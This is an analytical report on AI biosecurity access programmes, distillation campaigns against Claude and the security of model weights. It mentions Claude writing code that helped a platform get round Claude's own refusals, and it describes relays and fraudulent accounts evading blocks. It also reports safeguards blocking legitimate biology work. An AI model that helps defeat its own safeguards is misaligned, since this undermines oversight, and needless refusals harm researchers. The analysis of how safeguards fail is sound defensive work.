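A better argument for identity checks is that they make accounts hard to replace. A relay can open consumer subscriptions in days, but it can't easily produce an established research institution with a safety officer and a publication record. The checks would slow down a relay even if all its customers had innocent motives, so they control access without anyone having to judge intent.

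### The trusted access programmes of 2026

By May 2025 Anthropic was exempting some users from its classifiers. It vetted them manually for the legitimacy of their organisation, their compliance with its policies and their information security. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI turned such exceptions into regular programmes.

In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a model specialised in biology and drug discovery. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) notes that researchers were warning at the time that models trained on biological data could help design dangerous pathogens, and that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on such data. OpenAI first offered the model only to qualified business customers in the United States, then extended access to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September.

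In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Rosalind did better than the company's general model, GPT-5.4, on six of 11 kinds of research task. It improved most notably at designing the DNA and enzymes for molecular cloning, with which chatbots had given the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial no measurable help. A model that gives better advice on this would be useful to drug companies, but there is also a plausible case for keeping it from anonymous users.

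OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate tier for the company's general models. OpenAI also pays for selected developers and government partners to use GPT-Rosalind for early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

Anthropic moved more slowly. In late August, it offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to verified academic and nonprofit research groups in *Expanding support for scientists*, but biologists and chemists among them still had to use the Opus models because Claude Fable, the stronger model, blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. Verifying that someone ran a real laboratory was not enough to unlock Fable. Anthropic had just enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, that would unlock it.

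This has since become the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes how the program gives vetted researchers the advanced biological abilities of Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the more widely available Fable 5.2 but has different safeguards.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Organisations that prove their identity and have a research purpose consistent with their mission | General models for approved biology work | The customer oversees its users and reports suspected misuse within 24 hours |
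| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Organisations doing legitimate research of clear public benefit, with their own controls against misuse | A specialised biology model | The customer limits access to approved users in secure, managed environments |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Vetted life scientists | The advanced biological abilities of Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention by default for safety monitoring |

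OpenAI's terms for its general models leave much of the supervision to the customer. An organisation must name someone responsible for insider threats, regularly review who has access, provide a channel for reporting misconduct and carry out background checks where appropriate. It may use the models only for the activities in its approved application. OpenAI can suspend access at its discretion, without a refund.

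Anthropic's retention rule more directly addresses the problem in the chikungunya case, where the service kept no messages for investigators to review. But a drug company's questions can reveal what it is developing, so it may not want a supplier to store them. As a compromise, Anthropic plans to let customers keep the messages in their own storage and run automated monitoring on them there.

Supervising customers after they are admitted is probably at least as important as vetting them beforehand. Khan had a security clearance when he copied the centrifuge designs, and the army researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters worked in a government laboratory. Either of them might have passed an institutional check. Someone could also steal a vetted customer's access, or the customer could let a colleague use it. OpenAI's 24-hour reporting rule covers such incidents, but only once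 the customer suspects one.

### One company's account

The obvious complaint is that the public can't check the five cases. Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* quotes an X user who accused the media of repeating more Anthropic claims "that cannot be verified". It also mentions accusations that AI companies create panic to show how powerful their models are.

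Anthropic has commercial reasons to give this account. It recommends trusted access programmes and sells access through one. It is also moving into biology. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that it has a laboratory near San Francisco and bought the firm Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock.

However, the account also includes much that reflects badly on Anthropic. The platform came back within days, Claude wrote code that helped it avoid Claude's own refusals, and the filter let through a poxvirus application. These admissions make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the account, but its interpretations could still be wrong. A provider can be fairly confident about which messages it received, which model answered and what the classifier blocked. It is much harder for a provider to judge what a foreign laboratory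 is for, or whether an experiment took place. The AI companies and authorities that received Anthropic's findings on the chikungunya platform may be able to check some of this.

Anthropic (2026) agrees in its *Advanced AI Framework* that "self-assessment is not enough" and proposes that the law require large developers to engage independent evaluators, who would see unredacted risk reports and could ask about safeguards. However, it wants developers to report to government incidents such as stolen weights, a catastrophe that has caused harm, or a model that escapes control and injures someone, and none of the five cases would qualify. Anthropic also had not disclosed any independent assessment of chemical and biological risks for Mythos 5.1, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to examine for other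 dangers.

### No proof of harmful intent

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and its evidence wouldn't support such a claim. Two of the projects had stated medical aims, and another set out to weaken a virus. The military institute's involvement in the chikungunya case is a reason to look closer, but the United States also does biodefence research in an army laboratory.

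A scientist in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude, whether they study poxviruses or crop yields, so evading the block is poor evidence that they want a weapon. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of states it considers adversarial, it found about 35 separate research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science.

This reasoning also risks being circular. Anthropic argues that sophisticated weapons programmes disguise themselves as legitimate research, and the Soviet example shows that this has happened. But if innocent-looking work can count as a disguise, almost nothing a virologist in a restricted country does would count in their favour. Avoiding this requires some further sign, such as a mismatch between what a team tells its funder and what it does.

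The lack of proven intent doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have helped. A virus that honest scientists make more dangerous can still escape from a laboratory, and a government can later use results that its researchers produced for other reasons. A provider may reasonably refuse to help with such work without accusing anyone of bad intent. It would then make more sense for the provider to judge the project rather than the person, and to apply the same standard in every country.

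### Honest scientists in the wrong country

Regional blocks are a crude way to control dangerous knowledge because they stop a cancer researcher as readily as a weapons designer. The results of Anthropic's search suggest that many more ordinary scientists than dangerous ones evade the blocks. Experienced relay operators can get around them, so the blocks may most affect careful scientists who won't break the rules and are the least likely to cause trouble.

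Trusted access could be fairer if companies judged institutions one by one. OpenAI moved in that direction when it extended access from American customers to eligible organisations worldwide, although it still decides who is eligible. Governments can also limit which organisations get access. When export controls on Mythos 5 ended, Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations after the US government approved this. Programmes for organisations also leave out independent researchers, and small laboratories may find it difficult to take part if they have no one to appoint as head of insider threats.

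Safeguards also burden scientists in permitted countries. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers against the fallbacks in Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for people doing beneficial work.

How much this improves security depends on what the excluded researchers use instead. The chikungunya platform already had other models as fallbacks. A state laboratory that loses Claude therefore loses only Claude's advantage over the best model that will still answer. For the bird-flu researcher, who used two of Anthropic's weakest models, that advantage was probably small.

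## The 2026 distillation campaigns against Claude

To copy Claude's abilities, Chinese AI companies have used the same kind of reseller relay as the scientists who asked about viruses in Anthropic's biology cases. Anthropic accused three companies in February 2026 and had accused seven by September. The companies mostly collected Claude's answers about programming and reasoning. Anthropic claims that a model trained on such answers can also become more dangerous in biology and hacking, without Claude's safeguards. It has published detailed figures for the campaigns but no data to support that claim.

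### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, the model that answers is the teacher and the model that learns is the student. The student's developer collects questions, sends them to the teacher and records the answers. It then trains the student to assign those answers a high probability, by making this number as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log p_θ(yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

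- N is the number of recorded exchanges, and i counts through them.
- xᵢ is question i, and yᵢ,ₜ is token number t of the teacher's answer to it.
- θ stands for the student's weights.
- p_θ(…) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, after reading the question and the answer so far.
- L(θ) is the loss, which measures how badly the student predicts the teacher.

Suppose an answer has four tokens and the student gives each a probability of 0.5. The loss for that answer is −4 × log 0.5, or about 2.8. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.4, and the student will usually reproduce the teacher's answer.

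In the version of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in 2015, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible output, as dianawolftorres explains in a newsletter. Customers of a hosted model normally receive only the text, which carries less information per word than the probabilities would, so they need more of it to train a student.

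Recorded reasoning is especially valuable. Before answering a hard question, a model such as Claude writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, which its provider usually hides or shortens. A final answer that is a single number adds only a few terms to the sum above, and the student has to infer how the teacher reached it. The full reasoning may add thousands of terms, including the places where the teacher made a mistake and started again. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* similarly says that this hidden record can contain information missing from the answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities.

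A developer can also have the teacher model grade answers, then use the scores as rewards when training the student model. In the first campaigns that Anthropic described, DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria.

Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and Anthropic has improved its models this way. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission, typically with fraudulent accounts.

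### From 16 million exchanges to 151 million

The February disclosure covered over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

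The September figures were much larger. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran for the whole period given.

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
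| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The figures also include only the activity that Anthropic detected and felt able to attribute.

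Alibaba's campaign appears to have accelerated after Anthropic found it. In a letter to two senators on 10 June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, according to Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. That is about 640,000 a day. Unless Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges must have come in the eight weeks after 5 June, at more than two million a day.

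Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning on software engineering, code for AI chips and long autonomous tasks. Anthropic believes Alibaba used it to train three versions of its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as the work of their own models, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, some of which exposed customers' passwords and surveillance data to Anthropic.

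Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. It matched network addresses and payment patterns, and in Moonshot's case it also matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check this evidence because Anthropic has not released the underlying logs.

### Transcripts for sale

A company can obtain Claude's answers without querying Claude itself, because some relay operators save their customers' conversations and sell them, often without telling the customers. Anthropic found that SenseTime's training material included conversations bought from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own relay, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to harvest the conversations.

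This trade weakens any defence that looks for unusual requests. A programmer who reaches Claude through a relay asks ordinary questions at an ordinary pace, and the misuse begins only after Claude has answered. A provider also cannot recall the transcripts once a vendor has sold them. The Swiss had a similar problem with the Tinner files, but they knew who had made most of the copies.

### Do dangerous abilities come with the programming answers?

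Anthropic says it found in its own research that distilling a leading model can help another model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even if the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. It also says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to the other model.

It is plausible that a model distilled from Claude would lack Claude's safeguards, because collecting answers does not copy Anthropic's classifiers. The student model could learn Claude's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but only if the transcripts contained enough refusals, and conversations about programming contain very few. The student's developer can add its own refusal training, but DeepSeek-V3.1's low refusal rate in SecureBio's tests suggests that some developers do little of this.

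The claim about abilities needs more evidence than Anthropic has given. Its September report doesn't include the student model's name, any test scores or the amount of biology in the training exchanges. Without these, readers can't tell whether the student model improved slightly on textbook questions or became much better at planning something dangerous.

A reasonable argument supports the claim. A large student model has already been trained on a great deal of published biology. It may lack the ability to turn scattered facts into a sound plan, and it could learn some of this from Claude's reasoning about software. But better reasoning can't supply facts that the student never learned, and skill at debugging programs may not help much in working out why a cell culture failed.

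The closest published test of Anthropic's claim, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), found that a leading model's harmless chemistry answers could make open-weight models more capable of harmful chemistry tasks. This supports part of the claim, since the teacher model didn't have to give any dangerous answers. However, ordinary chemistry is much closer to chemical weapons than programming is to virology, so the result doesn't show how far abilities spread between distant subjects.

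Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog found that a student model can pick up a teacher's traits from unrelated data, but this probably doesn't support the claim. A student trained on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer owls too. The effect occurred only when teacher and student started from the same base model, and Claude and Qwen presumably have different base models. A preference for owls is also very different from an ability to plan experiments.

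A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could train one copy of an open-weight model on Claude's programming transcripts and another on the same amount of programming material from elsewhere, then give both the same biology test. The second copy is necessary because any further training might change the score. Anthropic could publish the difference in scores without publishing the questions. No outside group appears to have run this test with transcripts like those in the campaigns.

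If a student model can become more dangerous by training on exchanges about software, the dangerous ability will leak even when the biology classifier correctly passes every request. To prevent this, the provider would have to stop the distillation.

At least one company directly sought hacking ability. Before it released GLM-5.3, Zhipu built security exercises from public lists of software flaws and collected solutions from another American company's best model, using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. It had first tried Claude Fable, which has stronger cyber safeguards, but gave up on it after the safeguards degraded its results. Anthropic describes no campaign aimed at biology.

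### How much the students owe to Claude

An advisory from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese AI companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported in September. Anthropic had made a weaker claim in February, saying that the companies' progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, also calls distillation only part of the reason for their rapid progress, in an article from Just Security.

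Other evidence suggests that distillation plays a more limited role. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It found that distillation had spread from research into industry, but noted that the method can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing. It can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run.

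In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the later stage that refines how a model performs particular tasks, and so slows updates between major releases. A new flagship also needs a huge first round of training, which depends on computing power. If he is right, Claude's answers did more to improve how the student models used their knowledge than to add to it. That would fit the argument for transfer, because a developer would refine reasoning during post-training, but it would also mean that much of any dangerous ability came from the student's own training text.

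Moonshot told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. At the end of September, OpenAI attributed the core of a July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). OpenAI also did not say how much usable reasoning the operators had obtained, which one would need to know before crediting K3's abilities to the campaign.

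Even with a reliable count of exchanges, researchers couldn't tell how much the exchanges affected the student model. They would have to train the same student with and without them, and only the student's developer can do that properly.

### What the accused companies say, and what Anthropic stands to gain

Most of the accused companies have said little. Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately reply to Reuters in February. After the September accusations, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba had not answered a Chinese newspaper's questions about the June letter by press time.

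*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who called Anthropic's accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the leaders. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

China's Commerce Ministry has responded on the companies' behalf. In its first response on Kimi K3, translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry flatly denied distillation from American models and argued that the practice is widespread in both countries. These statements could both be true, since a company can distill its own models. In September the ministry accused the United States of double standards and threatened retaliation, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026).

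The complaint about double standards has some merit. Anthropic objects to others training on its model's writing, but it trained its own models on other people's writing and agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out. Still, using stolen payment cards and false identities is a different offence from using a text without permission, and the settlement has no bearing on whether Alibaba sent the requests.

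Anthropic also has a lot of money at stake. It was preparing to go public when it made the accusations, and cheaper rivals with similar abilities could reduce what investors will pay for its shares. It used the February disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports, which would slow the same rivals. A claim that distillation spreads dangerous biology turns a commercial loss into a national security issue, so it deserves more scrutiny than the exchange counts, which Anthropic could take from its own records. OpenAI reports a similar campaign, and Google has documented attempts against its Gemini models, but both companies have the same commercial interest.

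### What the defences cost ordinary users

Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which leaves less for a student model to learn from. Honest users also see less of the reasoning, including programmers who want to know why Claude made a mistake and researchers studying how it reaches conclusions.

A related safeguard, introduced with Fable 5.1, stops new API accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning. This also limits developers who have good reasons to edit long conversations, such as removing material that is no longer relevant.

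Anthropic detects distillation by looking at activity across accounts rather than at one request at a time. In its example, a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless if one person sends it, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. A company processing documents or a university testing models may also send thousands of similar prompts. Anthropic blocks requests and bans accounts only when it is confident, but it gives no false alarm rate, so outsiders can't judge how many honest customers it shuts out.

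Identity checks are the most intrusive defence. Anthropic may require users to prove who they are when it detects signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters most often exploited the accounts meant for these groups. These users now have to provide more personal information for access that used to be easy to get.

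The American agencies recommend sharing information about campaigns and making distillation more expensive, according to a summary by OffSeq. They also suggest adding carefully measured noise to answers. This technique is designed to protect individual records in a model's training data, so it may do little to stop someone from copying general abilities. Too much noise would also make the answers worse for everyone.

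The evidence on how well the defences work is mixed. Zhipu gave up on Fable but moved to models with weaker safeguards. Alibaba quickly switched to other accounts when Anthropic banned the first group. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains in the targeted skills with fewer exchanges than the companies collected. Blocking 90% of Alibaba's traffic would still have left 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as in the whole February disclosure.

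The best sign that safeguards against distillation are working is the delay of Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason for the delay. This is one anonymous account, and new limits on computing power were threatening to delay the model further.

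Withholding a model from the general public seems to have worked better so far. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is publicly available. However, this restriction also prevents most scientists from using them.

### Government action since September

According to Caixin Global (2026), the joint advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and alleged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of their activities. The advisory contained a warning and advice for American companies but imposed no penalties. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened to impose sanctions or put offenders on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. By 15 October, the government had not listed any of the Chinese open-weight developers over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning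 Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

The two governments had already discussed the subject in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

The strongest measure since then restricts access to computing power rather than copying. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence before certain overseas data centres can rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Guidance issued on 1 December gives some operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue. Anthropic had argued in February that such limits would also hinder distillation, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

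If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, it may have to wait more than a year between major releases instead of about six months. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen at first. He thinks the pressure to use domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to such restrictions.

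## The LLaMA leak and the security of model weights

Someone who obtains a model's weights has the model itself, rather than the imitation that distillation produces, and can run it outside the provider's controls. The best-known leak of this kind was of Meta's language model LLaMA in 2023. LLaMA was too weak to be much help to a weapons maker, but the leak matters because Meta relied on strangers to guard the file, and the weights leaked within a week.

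### One week in 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights for non-commercial research, deciding on each application separately. Access was meant for approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. About a week later, a 4chan user posted a link that let anyone download the files.

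*Runaway LLaMA* reports that the link led to the entire package of four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). At two bytes per parameter, the models take up about 236 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Vice called the incident the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model. At the time, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were keeping their newest models on their own servers.

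The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also share pieces of it with one another. No central server holds the file, so nobody can delete it at the source. Meta sent copyright complaints about online repositories that shared the link. Such complaints can make a file harder to find, but they don't delete copies people have already downloaded. Meta could also turn down new applicants, or take action against the leaker if it could identify them. But it could not recall the copies, see how people used them or correct a fault in them.

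The LLaMA files were raw models that continued whatever text they received, without refusal training, so the application process was the only safeguard. That was probably acceptable for a model of LLaMA's ability. In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, so it evidently didn't consider public access to such a model a grave danger. A developer whose model could help with a biological weapon would need much stronger security for the weights.

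*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts LLaMA as one of the most capable models of its time and treats the leak as irreversible. It adds a second, arguable case from January 2024 involving the French company Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of its older models. Neither leak appears to have required a break-in at the developer, because both companies had already given the weights to outsiders.

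### Why a few careful holders are not enough

A secret file stays secret only as long as every holder keeps it. Suppose that n people or organisations hold a copy, that each has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, and that they leak independently of one another. The probability that the file is still secret after t years is

P = (1 − p)^(n × t)

If each of 20 holders has a 2% chance of leaking the file in a given year, the file stays secret for one year with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Over five years this falls to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The file will probably leak in that time even though each holder has a 90% chance of not leaking it. If a research release gave the file to 200 such holders, it would have only about a 2% chance of staying secret for one year.

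The figures are invented, but the formula shows what a developer can change. Cutting the number of holders from 20 to five raises the five-year probability of no leak from 13% to about 60%. Keeping all 20 but making each a quarter as likely to leak has almost the same effect. The first option is easier to check, since a company can count the people who have a copy but can only guess how careful they are.

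In practice, the risks to different holders are correlated. If they all store the file with the same cloud company, one flaw there could expose every copy at once. For a given risk per holder, this overlap makes it more likely that nothing leaks, because the leaks are concentrated in fewer years. But developers rarely know the risk per holder, and a shared weakness may make it higher than they think.

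There can also be more holders than anyone realises. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as one way thieves could reach a model, and Swiss prosecutors found such a copy of the Tinners' weapon plans in their own archive. Even if an organisation's main copy is perfectly secure, thieves could still steal the model from a forgotten backup.

The 32 specialists whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted that a model can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile, since a company's researchers use its models all day. RAND recommends that staff work through restricted software that runs the model for them but doesn't let them copy the weights, which would resolve part of the disagreement.

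### Thirteen minutes or three months

Even a thief who reaches the weights still has to get them out, and here the size of a leading model helps the defender. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to send it is the size divided by the speed of the connection:

- at 10 gigabits a second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes;
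- at 1 megabit a second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

The faster speed is normal for a data centre. Limiting outgoing traffic to the slower speed gives security staff three months to notice an unusual transfer, though theft remains possible. Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, among other measures to protect its weights from non-state attackers.

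Such a limit is practical because text takes up little data. A token is about four bytes, so a connection of 1 megabit a second can carry roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 simultaneous users receiving 50 tokens a second each. A popular chatbot has far more users. Serving ten thousand at once would require 16 megabits a second, and a thief who could secretly use a connection of that size would have the whole model in under six days.

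A busy provider therefore can't rely on one low output limit for its entire service. It can give each group of machines its own limit, or check that outgoing data is text for customers. This difficulty may explain part of what RAND calls a heated debate over output limits. Some of its experts considered them extremely useful and harmless to normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

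A thief can also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. Using half a byte per number would cut the 93 days to about 46 but make the model somewhat worse. A limit on network traffic would not stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive. RAND therefore combines output limits with searches for unauthorised devices. At its higher security levels, it calls for hardware to enforce the limits, because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a limit set in software.

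### RAND's five security levels

RAND wanted AI companies and governments to be able to discuss security without arguing over hundreds of separate measures. Its researchers sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and asked experts how feasible each would be for each group. From this, they defined security levels (SLs) by the attackers that a system can probably stop.

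| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
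| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Output limits enforced by hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how badly a state wants the model. The top states can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but they run SL5-type operations against only a handful of targets. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

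The levels summarize expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about the highest levels. Their views on stopping states ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone to believing that no system would seriously hinder the most capable attackers. Public evidence probably cannot settle this, because the successful operations are secret.

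The value of confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read, was much less disputed. Ordinary encryption protects stored weights, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder could then copy them. In 2024 the technology wasn't ready for everyday use with large models.

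RAND also warns against averaging a company's security across different kinds of attack. A thief needs only one way in, and heavy spending on software security does not protect a company if it neglects bribery. A company can therefore adopt many SL4 measures and still have its weights stolen by an SL2 attacker.

### Which thieves matter most

RAND focuses on weights because stealing them avoids the cost of training. It cites an estimate of $78 million to train GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens with a finished model. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the way its numbers fit together, but might work this out from the structure of the weights. With both, the thief needs only suitable computers to run the model, whereas Khan's customers still had to find rotors and experienced engineers after they received the drawings.

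For biological and chemical weapons, who steals a model probably matters as much as whether it is stolen. A state that stole a leading model would have good reasons to keep it to itself, and may already have capable scientists and models of its own. A disgruntled employee or a hacker seeking fame might post the weights online, where small groups with no laboratory expertise could use them without safeguards. On this view, SL3 would prevent much of the danger from these weapons, and the higher levels would mainly protect a country's military and commercial lead.

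I find one weakness in that argument hard to dismiss.

A state that steals a model becomes another holder, and its agencies and contractors must also keep the file secret. By the earlier formula, each such theft makes an eventual public leak more likely, and the original developer cannot control how well the state guards its copy.

### Where the developers stand in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the security of the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, meaning a determined state could probably get in. This is an outside estimate, but it fits Anthropic's published 2025 standard, which was aimed at non-state attackers. According to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy also requires protection against insiders, and Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry, with safeguards that would apply even to a chief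 executive.

Anthropic presents its proposals for the industry as recommendations and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". SL4 would slow research and make daily work less convenient, so a company that accepted this alone might fall behind less careful rivals. That is a real difficulty, but if every company reasons this way, none will reach SL4.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists more ambitious research, including two "moonshot" projects that the company had started by April 2026. The public version sensibly omits some details to avoid helping attackers, but this means outsiders have to take much of the company's security on trust. But some gaps are public. The blog rud.is (2026), which examined Anthropic's August risk report, notes that the company's offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

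Work on the top level has only just produced written requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first version of a standard for data centres that could plausibly resist attacks by the most capable states, but its publication doesn't mean that any developer meets it.

### The Mythos incident: access without the file

In April 2026 Anthropic announced it would give a limited number of companies access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They had been using it regularly for about two weeks when the story appeared, and they showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

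The group's members used the chat service Discord to gather information about unreleased models. According to Fortune (2026), they gained access partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that the group reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own core systems were affected.

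Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group obtained the weights. Its members could send Mythos questions and read the answers, which is serious in itself because the model can find security flaws. But the model stayed on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access, examine any records of what it had asked, and change the safeguards. If the group had downloaded the weights, it could have kept using the model after being discovered and given copies to anyone.

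The contractors who used Claude without its biological weapons classifiers until April 2026 are a similar case. Constantin quotes Anthropic's admission that many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the lower of the company's two categories of chemical and biological threat. But the contractors did not need copies of the weights, so Anthropic could end the exposure on its own servers.

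Someone who only has access to a model can still come closer to possessing it through distillation, which RAND includes among its ways of stealing a model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, as rud.is notes, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore has to guard the public product at least as carefully as the restricted one.

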